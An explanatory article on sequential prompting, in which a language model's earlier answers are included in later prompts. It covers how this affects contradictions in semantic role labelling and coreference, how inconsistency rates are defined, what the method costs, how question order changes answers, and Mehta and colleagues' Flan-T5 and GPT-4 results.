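# Sequential prompting with earlier answers and its effect on consistency

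## Related questions, contradictory answers and how contradiction is measured

In sequential prompting, a user asks a language model several related questions in order and copies the earlier questions and the model's answers into each new prompt (the text to which the model responds). For example, the questions about the sentence "Elrond gave Aragorn the sword" might be "Who gave something?", "Who was given something?" and "What was given?" The user hopes that the model will contradict itself less than it would under separate prompting, where each question has its own prompt, without the answers to the others.

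Prompting a model separately for each question can produce contradictory answers. *Promptly Predicting Structures* (Mehta, Pyatkin and Srikumar, 2024) gives an example in which a hypothetical model offers two scored phrases for each question. For the giver it offers "Elrond" (2 points) and "Elrond gave" (1), for the recipient "Aragorn" (5) and "Elrond" (3), and for the thing given "Aragorn the sword" (5) and "the sword" (4). Taking the top phrase each time yields "Elrond", "Aragorn" and "Aragorn the sword", which makes Aragorn both the recipient and part of the gift. Only two of the eight possible combinations avoid overlap. The better of the two is the obvious reading, with "the sword" as the gift, and it scores one point less than the three top phrases.

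Actual models also give contradictory answers to related questions. Mehta and colleagues give an example based on a sentence about Keats, whose medical training made his family expect "a lifelong career in medicine, assuring financial security". When asked in separate prompts what would assure something and what would be assured, a model answered "financial security" both times.

Researchers use the term structured prediction for tasks like this one, whose output consists of several decisions that restrict one another. A constraint is a rule that the answers must satisfy together, and a valid structure is a set of answers that breaks no constraint. A valid structure can still be incorrect. If a model answers that Aragorn gave the sword to Elrond, the structure is valid because the three phrases don't overlap, but in the story Elrond gave it to Aragorn.

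Newer models still give contradictory answers to related questions. Pauk and Pacheco (2025), in *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction*, had models label the moral theme of politicians' tweets and the moral role of each person or thing mentioned. The roles had to match the theme, and no two entities in a tweet could share a role. When the models chose each label separately, GPT-5 broke the first rule 735 times and the second 82 times. The much smaller Llama-8B, run the same way on the same tweets, broke them 1,241 and 128 times.

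### Two tasks and their constraints

Most of the evidence on sequential prompting and its alternatives comes from two language tasks. One is semantic role labelling, which identifies who did what to whom, and often when and where, for a given verb. Linguists used to do this with fixed inventories of roles and very long manuals. *Question-Answer Driven Semantic Role Labeling* (He, Lewis and Zettlemoyer, 2015) replaced the inventories with plain questions. Annotators use a template to write questions about the verb and answer each with a phrase from the sentence, so "Who gave something?" replaces the label "agent". The instructions ran to 5 pages, compared with 89 for one of the older schemes. The format suits both untrained annotators and prompting because the sentence plus one question is already a usable prompt.

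FitzGerald, Michael and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale QA-SRL Parsing*, used crowd workers to build a much larger collection, with 265,140 valid question-answer pairs for 133,479 verbs, or about two questions per verb. To prevent redundancy, they did not allow answers to different questions about a verb to overlap.

That makes the rule a convention of the task rather than a law of logic, and human answers sometimes break it. One example in He and colleagues' paper is a sentence about fund managers with little cash. Annotators answered "What had someone held?" with "less cash on hand" and "Where had someone held something?" with "on hand". These answers don't contradict each other, but a model that gave both would break the rule. An overlap count is therefore a somewhat rough measure of self-contradiction, although overlaps like "Aragorn the sword" are plain mistakes.

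Coreference resolution, the task of grouping the mentions in a text (names, pronouns, noun phrases) by the person or thing they refer to, has a stricter constraint. In "Al requested Bob to give him the pen", "Al" and "him" refer to the same person, while "Bob" and "the pen" each form their own group. Mehta and colleagues turn the task into yes-or-no questions about whether two mentions refer to the same entity. The answers must be transitive, meaning that if A and B refer to the same entity, and B and C refer to the same entity, then A and C must too.

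*Enforcing Transitivity in Coreference Resolution* (Finkel and Manning, 2008) gives the standard example of how answers to related questions can contradict each other. "John Smith" plausibly matches "Smith", and "Smith" plausibly matches "Jane Smith". Each judgement is sensible alone, but together they imply that John and Jane are one person. Accepting both matches while denying that "John Smith" matches "Jane Smith" is a contradiction, because no grouping of the mentions fits all three answers. Three mentions give three yes/no questions and eight possible sets of answers. The three sets with exactly two yeses are contradictory, and the other five each describe a possible grouping.

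### Why separate prompting ignores the constraints

Write $X$ for the input sentence, $q_i$ for question number $i$, $y_i$ for its answer, and $Q$ and $Y$ for the full sets of questions and answers. Separate prompting treats the probability of the whole set as a product:

$$P(Y \mid X, Q) = \prod_i P(y_i \mid X, q_i)$$

Each factor contains only one answer, so changing the recipient from "Aragorn" to "Elrond" changes the recipient's factor and leaves the other two unchanged. A user who takes the model's top answer to each prompt therefore maximizes the product by maximizing each factor separately. A constraint involves two or more answers, so a clash between answers cannot make any single factor smaller.

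Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 that "John Smith" and "Smith" match, 0.6 that "Smith" and "Jane Smith" match, and 0.05 that "John Smith" and "Jane Smith" match. All three numbers are reasonable. Under the formula, the most probable set of answers is yes, yes and no, with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.95, or 0.342, but this set is impossible. The most probable valid groupings, which link "Smith" to just one of the other two names, each have a probability of 0.228. The three impossible sets together receive about 37% of the probability. Finkel and Manning call a model of this form degenerate because it assigns probability to groupings that make no sense.

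Separately prompted answers can still be consistent. All the prompts contain the same sentence, and a model that answers every question correctly will satisfy any constraint that the correct answers satisfy. But nothing in the formula prevents a contradiction when the model is unsure or wrong about something. Search algorithms outside the model can prevent contradictions by considering only valid sets of answers. Sequential prompting instead makes each later factor also depend on the earlier answers.

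### Counting contradictions

The usual measure is the inconsistency rate, ρ, which is the share of cases in which a constraint applies and the answers break it. Mehta and colleagues compute it differently for their two tasks.

For semantic role labelling, ρ is the share of answer pairs that overlap. "Elrond", "Aragorn" and "Aragorn the sword" make three pairs, one of which overlaps, so ρ is 1/3, but that one overlap makes the whole structure invalid. A rate of 33% can therefore mean that anywhere from a third to all of the structures are invalid, depending on how the overlaps are spread. The number of questions per verb also matters, because a verb with one question has no pairs and cannot contain an overlap, while a verb with two has one pair and a verb with five has ten.

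For coreference, ρ is the share of cases meeting a rule's condition in which the rule's conclusion fails. Take the sentence about Al and Bob, and suppose the model answers yes to "Al" and "him", yes to "him" and "Bob", and no to the other four pairs. Of the four possible groups of three mentions, only "Al", "him" and "Bob" has two yes answers, which means the third pair should also be a yes. The model answered no, so the conclusion failed in the only case where the condition held, and ρ is 100%.

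If the divisor were all four groups of three, the figure would be 25%. The choice between these divisors goes back to *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), which defines a global rate, ρ, over all examples and a conditional rate, τ, over the examples where the condition holds. The ρ that Mehta and colleagues use for coreference is Li's τ. The two rates can differ widely. Li and colleagues tested BERT, an older language model, on whether one sentence contradicts another, a relation that should hold in both directions or in neither. The same predictions from one version of the model broke this symmetry in 18.1% of all sentence pairs and in 59.6% of the pairs where the model had predicted a contradiction in at least one direction.

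Li and colleagues prefer to report both numbers because each can mislead on its own. A model can have a low global rate just because it rarely meets the condition. The conditional rate, ρ, corrects for this but doesn't show how many contradictions there are, so a model that seldom says yes can have a very high ρ with few contradictions. As a crude simplification, suppose a model says yes to each pair independently with probability $p$. Two links meet with probability $p^2$, and the third is then missing with probability $1-p$. At $p = 0.2$, the condition holds in 4 cases out of 100 and ρ is 80%, which gives 3.2 contradictions. At $p = 0.8$, the condition holds in 64 cases out of 100 and ρ is only 20%, but there are four times as many contradictions, 12.8.

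Something similar happened in Mehta and colleagues' coreference tests with separate prompting. On a dataset called ECB+, ρ was 80.78% for the instruction-trained model Flan-T5-XL and 48.56% for Macaw-3B, a question-answering model of about the same size. But Flan-T5-XL tended to answer no, and the condition held roughly four times as often for Macaw-3B. For every 100 such cases with Flan-T5-XL, there were about 400 with Macaw-3B, so Flan-T5-XL would produce about 81 contradictions and Macaw-3B about 194. Flan-T5-XL was also better at the yes/no questions themselves.

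Even within one task, a rate needs to be reported with its divisor, and rates from different tasks can't be compared at all, because an overlap rate of 40% and a transitivity rate of 40% are shares of different things. Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had models fill in a table of the time relations between all the events in a story, where "A before B" in one cell requires "B after A" in the mirror cell. Depending on the model, between 0.3% and 37.6% of pairs broke this rule, counting only pairs for which the model filled both cells legibly. Many cells were blank or unusable. Pauk and Pacheco give counts without a divisor, which can be used to compare GPT-5 with Llama-8B on the same tweets but have little other use.

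### Consistent answers and correct answers

Accuracy also comes in two forms. Question-level accuracy is the share of single answers that are correct. Structure-level accuracy is the share of whole structures in which every answer is correct, so one slip in a set of three costs the whole set. Neither of them is consistency, as four possible sets of answers to the Elrond questions show:

| Giver | Recipient | Thing given | Overlapping pairs | Correct answers | Whole structure correct |
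|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elrond | Aragorn | the sword | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | yes |
| Elrond | Aragorn | Aragorn the sword | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | no |
| Aragorn | Elrond | the sword | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | no |
| Elrond | Elrond | Elrond | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | no |

If the reference answers obey the constraint, a set of answers that breaks it must contain at least one wrong answer. But a consistent set can also contain wrong answers. The set with Aragorn as the giver is consistent, yet it has fewer correct answers than the overlapping set above it. Consistency is even easier to achieve in coreference, where a model that answers yes to every pair, or no to every pair, never breaks transitivity.

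In the table, an answer is correct only if it matches the reference word for word. Mehta and colleagues also use a looser test, which an answer passes if its head, the main word of the phrase, is right. "Aragorn the sword" might pass that test if a parser picks "sword" as the head, and then an invalid structure could count as fully correct.

The terms vary between papers. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested models on families of five questions, each made up of a logic question and four rewordings of it, such as a double negation. GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of the original questions right but answered all five versions correctly in only 60.3% of the families. Gu and Chen call the lower figure "family consistency", but it is structure-level accuracy in the sense used here, because a family passes only when every answer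 is correct. A model that gave the same wrong verdict on all five versions would be fully consistent and still fail. The drop is partly due to some rewordings being harder than the original, and not only to the requirement that all five answers be right. When the rewording was the contrapositive ("if not B, then not A" for "if A, then B"), the model got both it and the original right in only 72.4% of cases.

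When Mehta and colleagues tried sequential prompting on semantic role labelling, they also wrote the no-overlap rule into the prompt. In a footnote, they concede that stating the rule there does not guarantee a valid structure, but conjecture that "exposure to preceding predictions may help reduce inconsistencies nonetheless". Exposure means that the prompt for a later question includes the model's earlier answers. The conjecture concerns only ρ. A model could support it by moving from the second row of the table to the third, replacing an overlapping set that has two correct answers with a valid set that has one.

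## How earlier answers enter the next prompt, and why question order matters

Flan-T5-XL, the model that Mehta and colleagues prompted sequentially, keeps no memory between calls, so its earlier answers can affect later ones only if the user includes them in the text of each new prompt.

The first prompt for the Elrond sentence contains the sentence followed by "In the above sentence, Who gave something?" The model answers "Elrond". Separate prompting would use the same prompt for this question. The second prompt opens with a stated constraint, an instruction to give answers "such that the answers do not overlap". It then gives the sentence, the first question with its answer, the second question, and a reminder to use only words from the sentence. The third prompt has the same layout, with one more answered question.

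| Prompt | Stated constraint | Earlier questions and answers | New question | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | none | Who gave something? | Elrond |
| 2 | yes | Who gave something? Elrond | Who was given something? | Aragorn |
| 3 | yes | Who gave something? Elrond. Who was given something? Aragorn | What was given? | the sword |

The first prompt is the same under both methods, so sequential prompting cannot improve the first answer, and it changes nothing for a verb with only one question. From the second question on, the sequential prompt differs from the separate one in the stated constraint and the reminder, as well as in exposure to earlier answers. A difference in results therefore can't be attributed to that exposure alone.

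For each earlier question, the new prompt includes only the phrase that the model chose, without the runner-up or the scores, so an answer that barely won looks the same as one that won easily. The earlier answers also stay fixed, so the model cannot change them, even if the third question makes it obvious that the first answer was wrong.

With a chat model, the user can keep the questions and answers as separate messages in one conversation, which the software resends in full with each new question. Merging them into a single message can lead to different answers. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, kept the messages separate because merging them changes the roles and formatting around the text, and therefore the model's answer probabilities.

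### What the sequential formula can express

With the earlier questions and answers added to each factor, the formula for separate prompting becomes:

$$P(Y \mid X, Q) = \prod_i P(y_i \mid X, q_1, \dots, q_i, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

When the prompt includes earlier answers, the model can assign a lower probability to an answer that contradicts them. In the example with John Smith, Smith and Jane Smith, separate prompting gave the impossible combination of yes, yes and no a probability of 0.342. With the first two yeses in the prompt, the model can raise the probability of a third yes from 0.05 to 1, which reduces the probability of the impossible combination to 0. It can also lower the probability that "Smith" matches "Jane Smith" after it has matched "John Smith" with "Smith". Both changes prevent the contradiction, but the first merges John and Jane into one person.

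The formula allows such shifts but does not require them. If the model's earlier answers have no effect on its later ones, every factor and the product are the same as under separate prompting.

All-at-once prompting also lets later answers depend on earlier ones. The user puts all the questions in one prompt, and the model writes its answers from left to right, so the second answer comes after the first in the same text. The difference is that the model sees every question from the start:

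$$P(Y \mid X, Q) = \prod_i P(y_i \mid X, q_1, \dots, q_n, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Including both questions in the prompt can help with the first answer. If "What was given?" comes first on its own, nothing in the prompt indicates that a question about the recipient will follow. If the prompt includes both questions, the model has a reason to leave "Aragorn" out of its first answer, though the prompt still doesn't contain the answer to the recipient question. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly note that in *SCBO*, a method for predicting survey answers in batches, later predictions can use earlier ones, but not the other way round.

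Mehta and colleagues used all-at-once prompting for GPT-4. They numbered the questions and instructed the model to give answers that were parts of the sentence and did not overlap. With this method, the user has to split the output into separate answers. GPT-4 mostly numbered its answers as the template required, but it sometimes dropped the label when there was only one question. In rare cases it wrote "None of the above choices", which the researchers counted as no answer.

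### Calls and prompt length

Let $s$ be the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the text that all the prompts share, such as the sentence and the instructions. Suppose each question has $q$ tokens and each answer has $a$. In a sequence, the prompt for question $i$ includes the $i-1$ earlier question-answer pairs, so it has $s + q + (i-1)(q+a)$ tokens. The table gives the total for $n$ questions.

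Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues (2025) measured token counts and run times in *QSTN*, a software package for giving questionnaires to language models. They had Llama-3.3-70B answer 16 survey questions in the role of each of 7,530 respondents. The token counts are for one respondent, and the times are for the whole run, which they repeated with three random seeds.

| Scheme | Calls | Total prompt tokens | Measured tokens, 16 questions | Measured time |
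|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | $n$ | $n(s+q)$ | 4,288 | 3 h 22 min |
| Sequential | $n$ | $n(s+q) + (q+a)\,n(n-1)/2$ | 8,216 | 9 h 29 min |
| All-at-once | 1 | $s + nq$ | 723 | 1 h 35 min |

Sequential prompting took almost three times as long as separate prompting and six times as long as all-at-once prompting, even though the software automatically reuses its computations for text shared by several prompts. The sequential calls for any one respondent also have to run one after another, because each prompt includes the answer to the previous one. Separate prompts can all run at the same time.

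The extra tokens come from repeating earlier question-answer pairs. Sixteen questions require 120 repetitions, at about 33 tokens each in this experiment. Repetitions grow with the square of the number of questions. A verb with two questions needs only one repetition, so the extra tokens hardly matter for semantic role labelling. In coreference resolution, 20 mentions make 190 yes/no questions and 17,955 repetitions. Mehta and colleagues give the size of these structures as one reason sequential prompting is difficult there.

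A user can also split the $n$ questions into batches of $C$ and put each batch in one prompt. The shared text then appears $n/C$ times instead of $n$ times. This saves many tokens when the shared text is long. In one of the surveys that Li, Wang and colleagues used, the shared text averaged 491 tokens per prompt, compared with 71 for the question itself. Across four surveys and four models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max, batching cut prompt tokens by 30% to 71%.

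All-at-once and separate prompting, which need less computation than sequential prompting, did not lead to worse answers in these experiments. Kreutner and colleagues used questions about how warmly the respondent felt towards various groups, on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama-3.3-70B missed the real answers by an average of 18.2 points with sequential prompting, 17.7 with all-at-once prompting and 17.9 with separate prompting. The researchers consider such differences marginal. They found larger effects on the spread of answers within population groups, where sequential prompting came closer to the real respondents than separate prompting did for nine of the ten models. They recommend all-at-once prompting as the default, after testing it with the model and task at hand.

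Li, Wang and colleagues found that batching raised accuracy in 46 of 48 combinations of survey, model and number of examples. However, questions in a batch also shared a larger set of the respondent's real answers to other questions, so the gain can't all be attributed to the model's own earlier answers. Neither survey experiment has constraints in the sense used here, since someone may feel warmly towards two opposed groups. The researchers also did not count contradictions.

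### Early commitment

Sequential prompting normally keeps only the top answer at each step, which is called greedy search. This can miss the set of answers to which the model assigns the highest joint probability.

Suppose the first question has two possible answers, a with a probability of 0.55 and b with 0.45. The most likely answer to the second question has a probability of 0.5 after a and 0.95 after b. Greedy search picks a and ends with a pair whose probability is 0.55 × 0.5, or 0.275. The most likely pair starts with b and has a probability of 0.45 × 0.95, or 0.4275. Greedy search misses this pair because it rejects b before reaching the second question.

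Separate prompting doesn't have this problem, because no answer affects the probabilities of the others.

Beam search reduces the problem by keeping several partial sets of answers. If the user keeps two, both a and b remain after the first step. The user then asks the second question twice, once after each answer, and compares the complete pairs. This finds the pair with a probability of 0.4275.

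A beam can still be too narrow. Suppose three first answers have probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, and the most probable second answers after them have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The most probable pair starts with the third answer (0.25, against 0.2 and 0.175), but a beam of two drops that answer at the first step. A wider beam takes more calls, up to $1 + w(n-1)$ for $w$ partial sets instead of $n$ for one, and the user needs access to the model's probabilities.

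Mehta and colleagues used beam search with a width of 20, but only to find good phrases for one question at a time, so it didn't revise the answers to earlier questions. Even a beam search over whole sets of answers only finds sets to which the model assigns higher probability, and these may not be valid or correct.

### Why the order of the questions matters

Question order can change the answers, as the scored phrases for the Elrond sentence show. This assumes that the model obeys the stated constraint and takes the highest-scoring phrase that doesn't overlap with its earlier answers. In the usual order, it answers "Elrond" and "Aragorn", passes over "Aragorn the sword", and correctly ends with "the sword". In the reverse order, it starts with "Aragorn the sword", so the recipient has to be "Elrond" and neither phrase for the giver is left. Mehta and colleagues asked the questions in the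 order the datasets list them.

Greedy search can depend on the order even when a model's probabilities fit together perfectly. To see this, extend the example with a and b. Let the second question have three possible answers, x, y and z, and give every pair a probability:

| | x | y | z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.275 | 0.165 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| b | 0.0225 | 0.4275 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Total | 0.2975 | 0.5925 | 0.11 | 1 |

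If the first question comes first, greedy search picks a and then x, as before. If the second question comes first, greedy search picks y, which has a total probability of 0.5925. The probability of b given y is 0.4275 / 0.5925, or about 0.72, so the search then picks b and ends with the best pair.

The order does not change the probability of any pair in the table. For b and y, it is 0.45 × 0.95 in one order and 0.5925 × 0.72 in the other, and both equal 0.4275 apart from rounding. This follows from the chain rule of probability. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) points out that $K$ variables have $K!$ such products, one for each order, all equal to the same joint probability. A user who compared all the complete pairs in a coherent joint distribution like this one would therefore get the same result in either order.

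A language model's next-token probabilities define a distribution over texts, but reversing the order of the questions in a prompt produces a different text. Nothing guarantees that the probabilities the model computes from the two prompts will agree.

Similar disagreements appear at the level of single tokens. In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved that a true probability distribution gives a passage the same probability whatever order its tokens are predicted in. They then trained 27 versions of GPT-2, a small, older language model, on neuroscience papers with the tokens in forward, backward or scrambled order. The forward and backward models almost agreed, although the forward models predicted the text slightly better and their lead grew with model size. The scrambled models did much worse. Each model learned only one order, so the gaps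 may partly reflect how hard each order is to learn.

Yao (2026), in *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models*, instead scored the same 1,000 web passages in several token orders with a single model, LLaDA-2.1-mini, which can fill in missing tokens in any order. The average log-probability per token ranged from -3.00 to -3.49, a difference of about 1.6 times in probability per token. The lowest value came from an artificial order that always revealed the least expected token first. Ordinary chat models write from left to right, so this experiment doesn't measure how they react to reordered questions.

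*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) is closer to sequential prompting because it studies a model's own outputs in its context. If a coherent system generates further observations and adds them to its context, its predictions should stay the same on average, since it has learned nothing new. Leading models of the time failed this test, which a model must pass for the order of observations not to matter. The probabilities in the table above meet the equivalent condition for two questions. The probability of y is 0.3 after a and 0.95 after b, so the weighted average is 0.55 × 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.95 = 0.5925, the same as when the second question comes first.

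#### Question-order effects

People's answers also depend on question order. Kang cites a 1997 Gallup poll in which half the respondents rated Bill Clinton's honesty before Al Gore's, and half rated them in the reverse order. The share who called Clinton honest was 50% when he came first and 57% when he came second. For Gore, it was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second.

Kang tested the model Qwen3-4B on 18 pairs of questions, most of them from old polls. The procedure resembled sequential prompting, except that it continued from both possible answers to the first question. Kang asked the first question and recorded the probability of each answer. Kang then added each answer separately to the conversation history, even if it was very improbable, and recorded the probabilities for the second question. Kang repeated these steps with the questions in reverse order. Reversing the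 order changed the overall probability of an answer to at least one question by more than 10 percentage points in 14 of the 18 pairs, and by more than 90 points in two.

For one pair of questions, the model always gave the same answer to both, but the order affected how often that answer was yes. In one order, it said yes to both with 39% probability and no to both with 61%. In the other, it always said no to both. Checking each conversation for contradictions would find no problem in either order.

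These shifts are hard to interpret. For 17 of the 18 pairs, most of the probabilities were above 99% or below 1%, so reversing the order tended to flip an answer completely or leave it unchanged. The model also reacted to arbitrary labels. It had to answer 13 of the pairs with the letter A or B, and in 8 of those, swapping the letters substantially changed the size or pattern of the order effect. Most of the shift in the pair with matching answers came from one of the two labellings. Kang describes the test as a pilot and does not generalize from this one small model.

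*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that four other models were also sensitive to question order. In a simulated survey on affordable housing, the researchers randomized whether the question about nearby housing or the one about distant housing came first. The order shifted a measure of how much proximity mattered by 0.10 to 0.37, depending on the model. Among human respondents, the shift was 0.036 and not reliably different from zero. But the researchers did not directly test the difference between models and people, so the models may not be more sensitive than people.

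Li, Wang and colleagues put the easiest questions first, so that later predictions build on more reliable ones. They count a question as easy if the prompt includes the respondent's real answer to a similar question. Accuracy fell when they used a random order, but they also shuffled the example answers, so the drop can't be attributed to question order alone.

### Averaging over orders and scoring answers together

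A user can average the predictions from several question orders instead of looking for the best one. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) gives a mathematical reason to do so. The regret of using one order (its extra loss compared with an ideal predictor) equals the regret of the averaged prediction plus an amount that is never negative.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.3 in another. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so the losses are 0.11 and 1.20, or 0.65 on average. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.6, which has a loss of 0.51. Averaging is therefore better than picking an order at random, although a user who happened to pick the first order would do better.

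Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *Large (Vision) Language Models Are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*, combine averaging with a search over whole sets of answers, which they call joint inference. They start from the same kind of product as sequential prompting. Each item $x_n$ (a film review to classify, for instance) comes after earlier items and the answers proposed for them. The score of a complete set of answers for $M$ items is

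$$J(y_1, \dots, y_M) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log P(y_n \mid x_n, (x_1,y_1), \dots, (x_{n-1},y_{n-1}))\right]$$

where the average runs over random sequences of $N$ items. The researchers average because the correct answers don't depend on the order of the items.

An exact search for the best set of answers is impractical. For $M$ items with $K$ possible answers each, asked in sequences of $N$, it takes $K^M M^N$ model calls, or about 168 billion for 20 yes/no items in sequences of four. Gadetsky and colleagues therefore developed two approximations.

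The first approximation trains the model to give answers with a high joint score. This training alone can lead the model to give the same answer for every item, because the model is more likely to predict an answer that already appears many times in its context. Such answers are consistent but uninformative, like answering no to every coreference question. To prevent this, the researchers added a reward for using a variety of answers.

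The second approximation needs no training and no access to the model's probabilities. The model first answers every item separately. In each later round, it answers every item again with a prompt that includes a random selection of other items and their answers from the previous round. Unlike in sequential prompting, answers can change after the first pass, and any item can influence any other. Each round requires a new call for every item.

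Both approximations raised Llama-3.1-8B's average score on 13 language tasks, from 60.1% with separate prompting to 83.1% after the training and 79.3% with the repeated rounds. With correct example answers in the prompt, the average was 82.6%, so the model's own unchecked answers were almost as useful. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, repeated rounds raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 52.2% to 91.4%. Correct examples gave 89.9%, which suggests that much of the gain came simply from having worked examples in the prompt. On MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, the same model's score fell slightly, from 37.3% to 36.4%.

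A model that doesn't benefit from correct examples is unlikely to benefit from its own earlier answers. The items in these tasks also don't restrict one another. For example, a positive review can be followed by any kind of review. Earlier answers therefore help by illustrating the task, and the gains are little evidence of whether the method reduces contradictions.

### The name "iterative prompting"

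Mehta and colleagues call sequential prompting "iterative prompting", a term they take from *Iteratively Prompt Pre-trained Language Models for Chain of Thought* (Wang, Deng and Sun, 2022). Wang and colleagues wanted a model to recall a chain of facts. For example, to find where Gwilym Lloyd George's father was born, the model must first recall that his father was David Lloyd George, and then recall where David was born. Their formula has the same form as the one for sequential prompting, but with recalled facts in place of answers, so each fact depends on the original question and all the earlier facts.

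Unlike the Elrond template, these prompts were numbers that the main model, BART-large, could process directly. Wang and colleagues trained a small second model to produce a new prompt for each step. They also tried established training methods, with the main model producing the facts either step by step or all in one output. On questions that required a chain of facts from Wikipedia, a fully retrained BART-large recalled all the necessary facts in 26.3% of cases when it worked step by step and in 10.3% when it produced them together. On a second dataset, about categories such as whales and mammals, the step-by-step version did no better (41.3% against 41.8%).

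The first result is less relevant to sequential prompting than the shared name suggests. A model can't look up the father's birthplace until it knows who the father is, so the earlier fact supplies part of the next question. In semantic role labelling, each question makes sense without the others, and an earlier answer only narrows down the possible next answers. Wang and colleagues did not test whether this narrowing reduces contradictions.

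"Iterative prompting" can also mean asking the same question again, as Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) use it in *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness*. They gave GPT-3.5, now an old model, multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and followed each answer with "Are you sure?" Accuracy fell from about 70% to about 45% after one such prompt. The model often apologized and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Accuracy was higher when they repeated the question instead.

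The model sees its earlier answers in both methods. Krishna and colleagues invite the model to revise an answer, and their follow-up question may imply that the answer was wrong. In sequential prompting, the user asks each question once and treats the earlier answers as settled, so the drop from 70% to 45% is not evidence against sequential prompting.

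## The semantic role labelling experiment

Mehta and colleagues tested their conjecture about exposure on Flan-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model from 2022. They had it answer the same questions with separate and sequential prompts. They scored each set of answers twice, first as the model gave them and then after constrained inference, in which a search algorithm outside the model picks the best-scoring phrases that don't overlap.

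The questions came from two collections. QA-SRL wiki is the Wikipedia part of He and colleagues' data, with about 10,800 question-answer pairs for 4,440 verbs. FitzGerald and colleagues' QA-SRL 2.0 is about 25 times as large and also covers news and science textbooks. Mehta and colleagues did not train the model on either collection, and the prompts in the main test contained no worked examples. The accuracy figures below use the looser scoring rule, under which an answer is correct if the head of the phrase is right.

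| Questions and prompts | Overlapping pairs (ρ) | Correct answers | Correct structures | Correct structures after constrained inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA-SRL wiki, separate | 87.16% | 36.76% | 11.20% | 18.48% |
| QA-SRL wiki, sequential | 49.79% | 59.47% | 33.60% | 36.17% |
| QA-SRL 2.0, separate | 58.19% | 61.92% | 40.37% | 48.68% |
| QA-SRL 2.0, sequential | 42.11% | 68.84% | 49.29% | 55.41% |

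Contradictions became rarer and accuracy rose on both collections. Results also improved under the stricter test, which requires every word to match, though scores were lower. Structure-level accuracy rose from 3.47% to 12.32% on QA-SRL wiki and from 26.53% to 32.86% on QA-SRL 2.0.

The percentages for QA-SRL wiki fit a test set of 893 verbs, close to the 898 in the test portion He and colleagues describe. The number of verbs with every answer right therefore rose from 100 to 300. In a test set of this size, random variation in which sentences are included can move a structure-level figure by about three percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the gain.

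Even so, half of the pairs on QA-SRL wiki overlapped. Because the questions were asked in sequence, the prompt for the later answer in each of these pairs included both the earlier answer and the instruction not to overlap.

Both methods use the same first prompt, so the whole gain must come from the later questions. The test portion of QA-SRL wiki has about 2.45 questions per verb, so about 59% of its questions are later ones. A rise of 22.7 percentage points over all questions therefore means a rise of about 38 points on the later ones. QA-SRL 2.0 has about two questions per verb, so its overall rise of 6.9 points means a rise of about 14 points on the later questions.

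### Better candidates as well as fewer overlaps

Sequential prompting kept at least three quarters of its lead in structure-level accuracy after constrained inference removed the overlaps from both sets of answers. The lead shrank from 22.4 to 17.7 points on QA-SRL wiki and from 8.9 to 6.7 on QA-SRL 2.0. If sequential prompting had helped only by preventing overlaps, most of the lead should have disappeared, so it also gave constrained inference better phrases, or better scores for them, to choose from.

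Some of the remaining lead may come from limits of the search, which considers 20 phrases per question and a limited number of combinations. If none of those combinations answers every question without an overlap, the search leaves a question unanswered, which counts as a mistake. This could happen more often with separate prompts, whose top phrases overlapped heavily.

The search also uses only scores that the model has already produced. If it replaces the first answer in a sequence, the scores for the second answer still come from a prompt that contained the original first answer, so they may not suit the replacement. Sequential prompting performed better despite this mismatch.

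On QA-SRL 2.0, separate prompts with constrained inference and sequential prompts without it had similar structure-level accuracy (48.68% and 49.29%). Constrained inference was clearly better on exact matches (37.23% against 32.86%) and left no overlaps. On QA-SRL wiki, sequential prompting was better on both measures. Combining the two methods worked better than using either one alone on both collections.

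### T5-3B and GPT-4

Mehta and colleagues also tested T5-3B, an older model of the same size without Flan-T5's instruction training, using only separate prompts. It contradicted itself less than Flan-T5 did with exposure:

| Model and prompts | ρ, wiki | Correct structures, wiki | ρ, 2.0 | Correct structures, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL, separate | 87.16% | 11.20% | 58.19% | 40.37% |
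| Flan-T5-XL, sequential | 49.79% | 33.60% | 42.11% | 49.29% |
| T5-3B, separate | 34.30% | 36.17% | 39.06% | 46.35% |
| GPT-4, all-at-once | 5.61% | 62.93% | 7.18% | 76.89% |

On QA-SRL wiki, Flan-T5 with sequential prompting was about as accurate as T5-3B but much less consistent. Its large gain on this dataset therefore mostly reflects how poorly it did without sequential prompting. On QA-SRL 2.0, Flan-T5 with sequential prompting had slightly more overlaps than T5-3B but also more correct structures.

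Flan-T5's poor initial results may have more to do with the prompt than with the model. Mehta and colleagues used a question-answering format specified by T5's developers for T5-3B, but a format of their own for Flan-T5. They tried the sequential template only on Flan-T5, because instruction training lets a user state a constraint in words. The experiment therefore can't show whether sequential prompting would help a model that already does fairly well with separate prompts.

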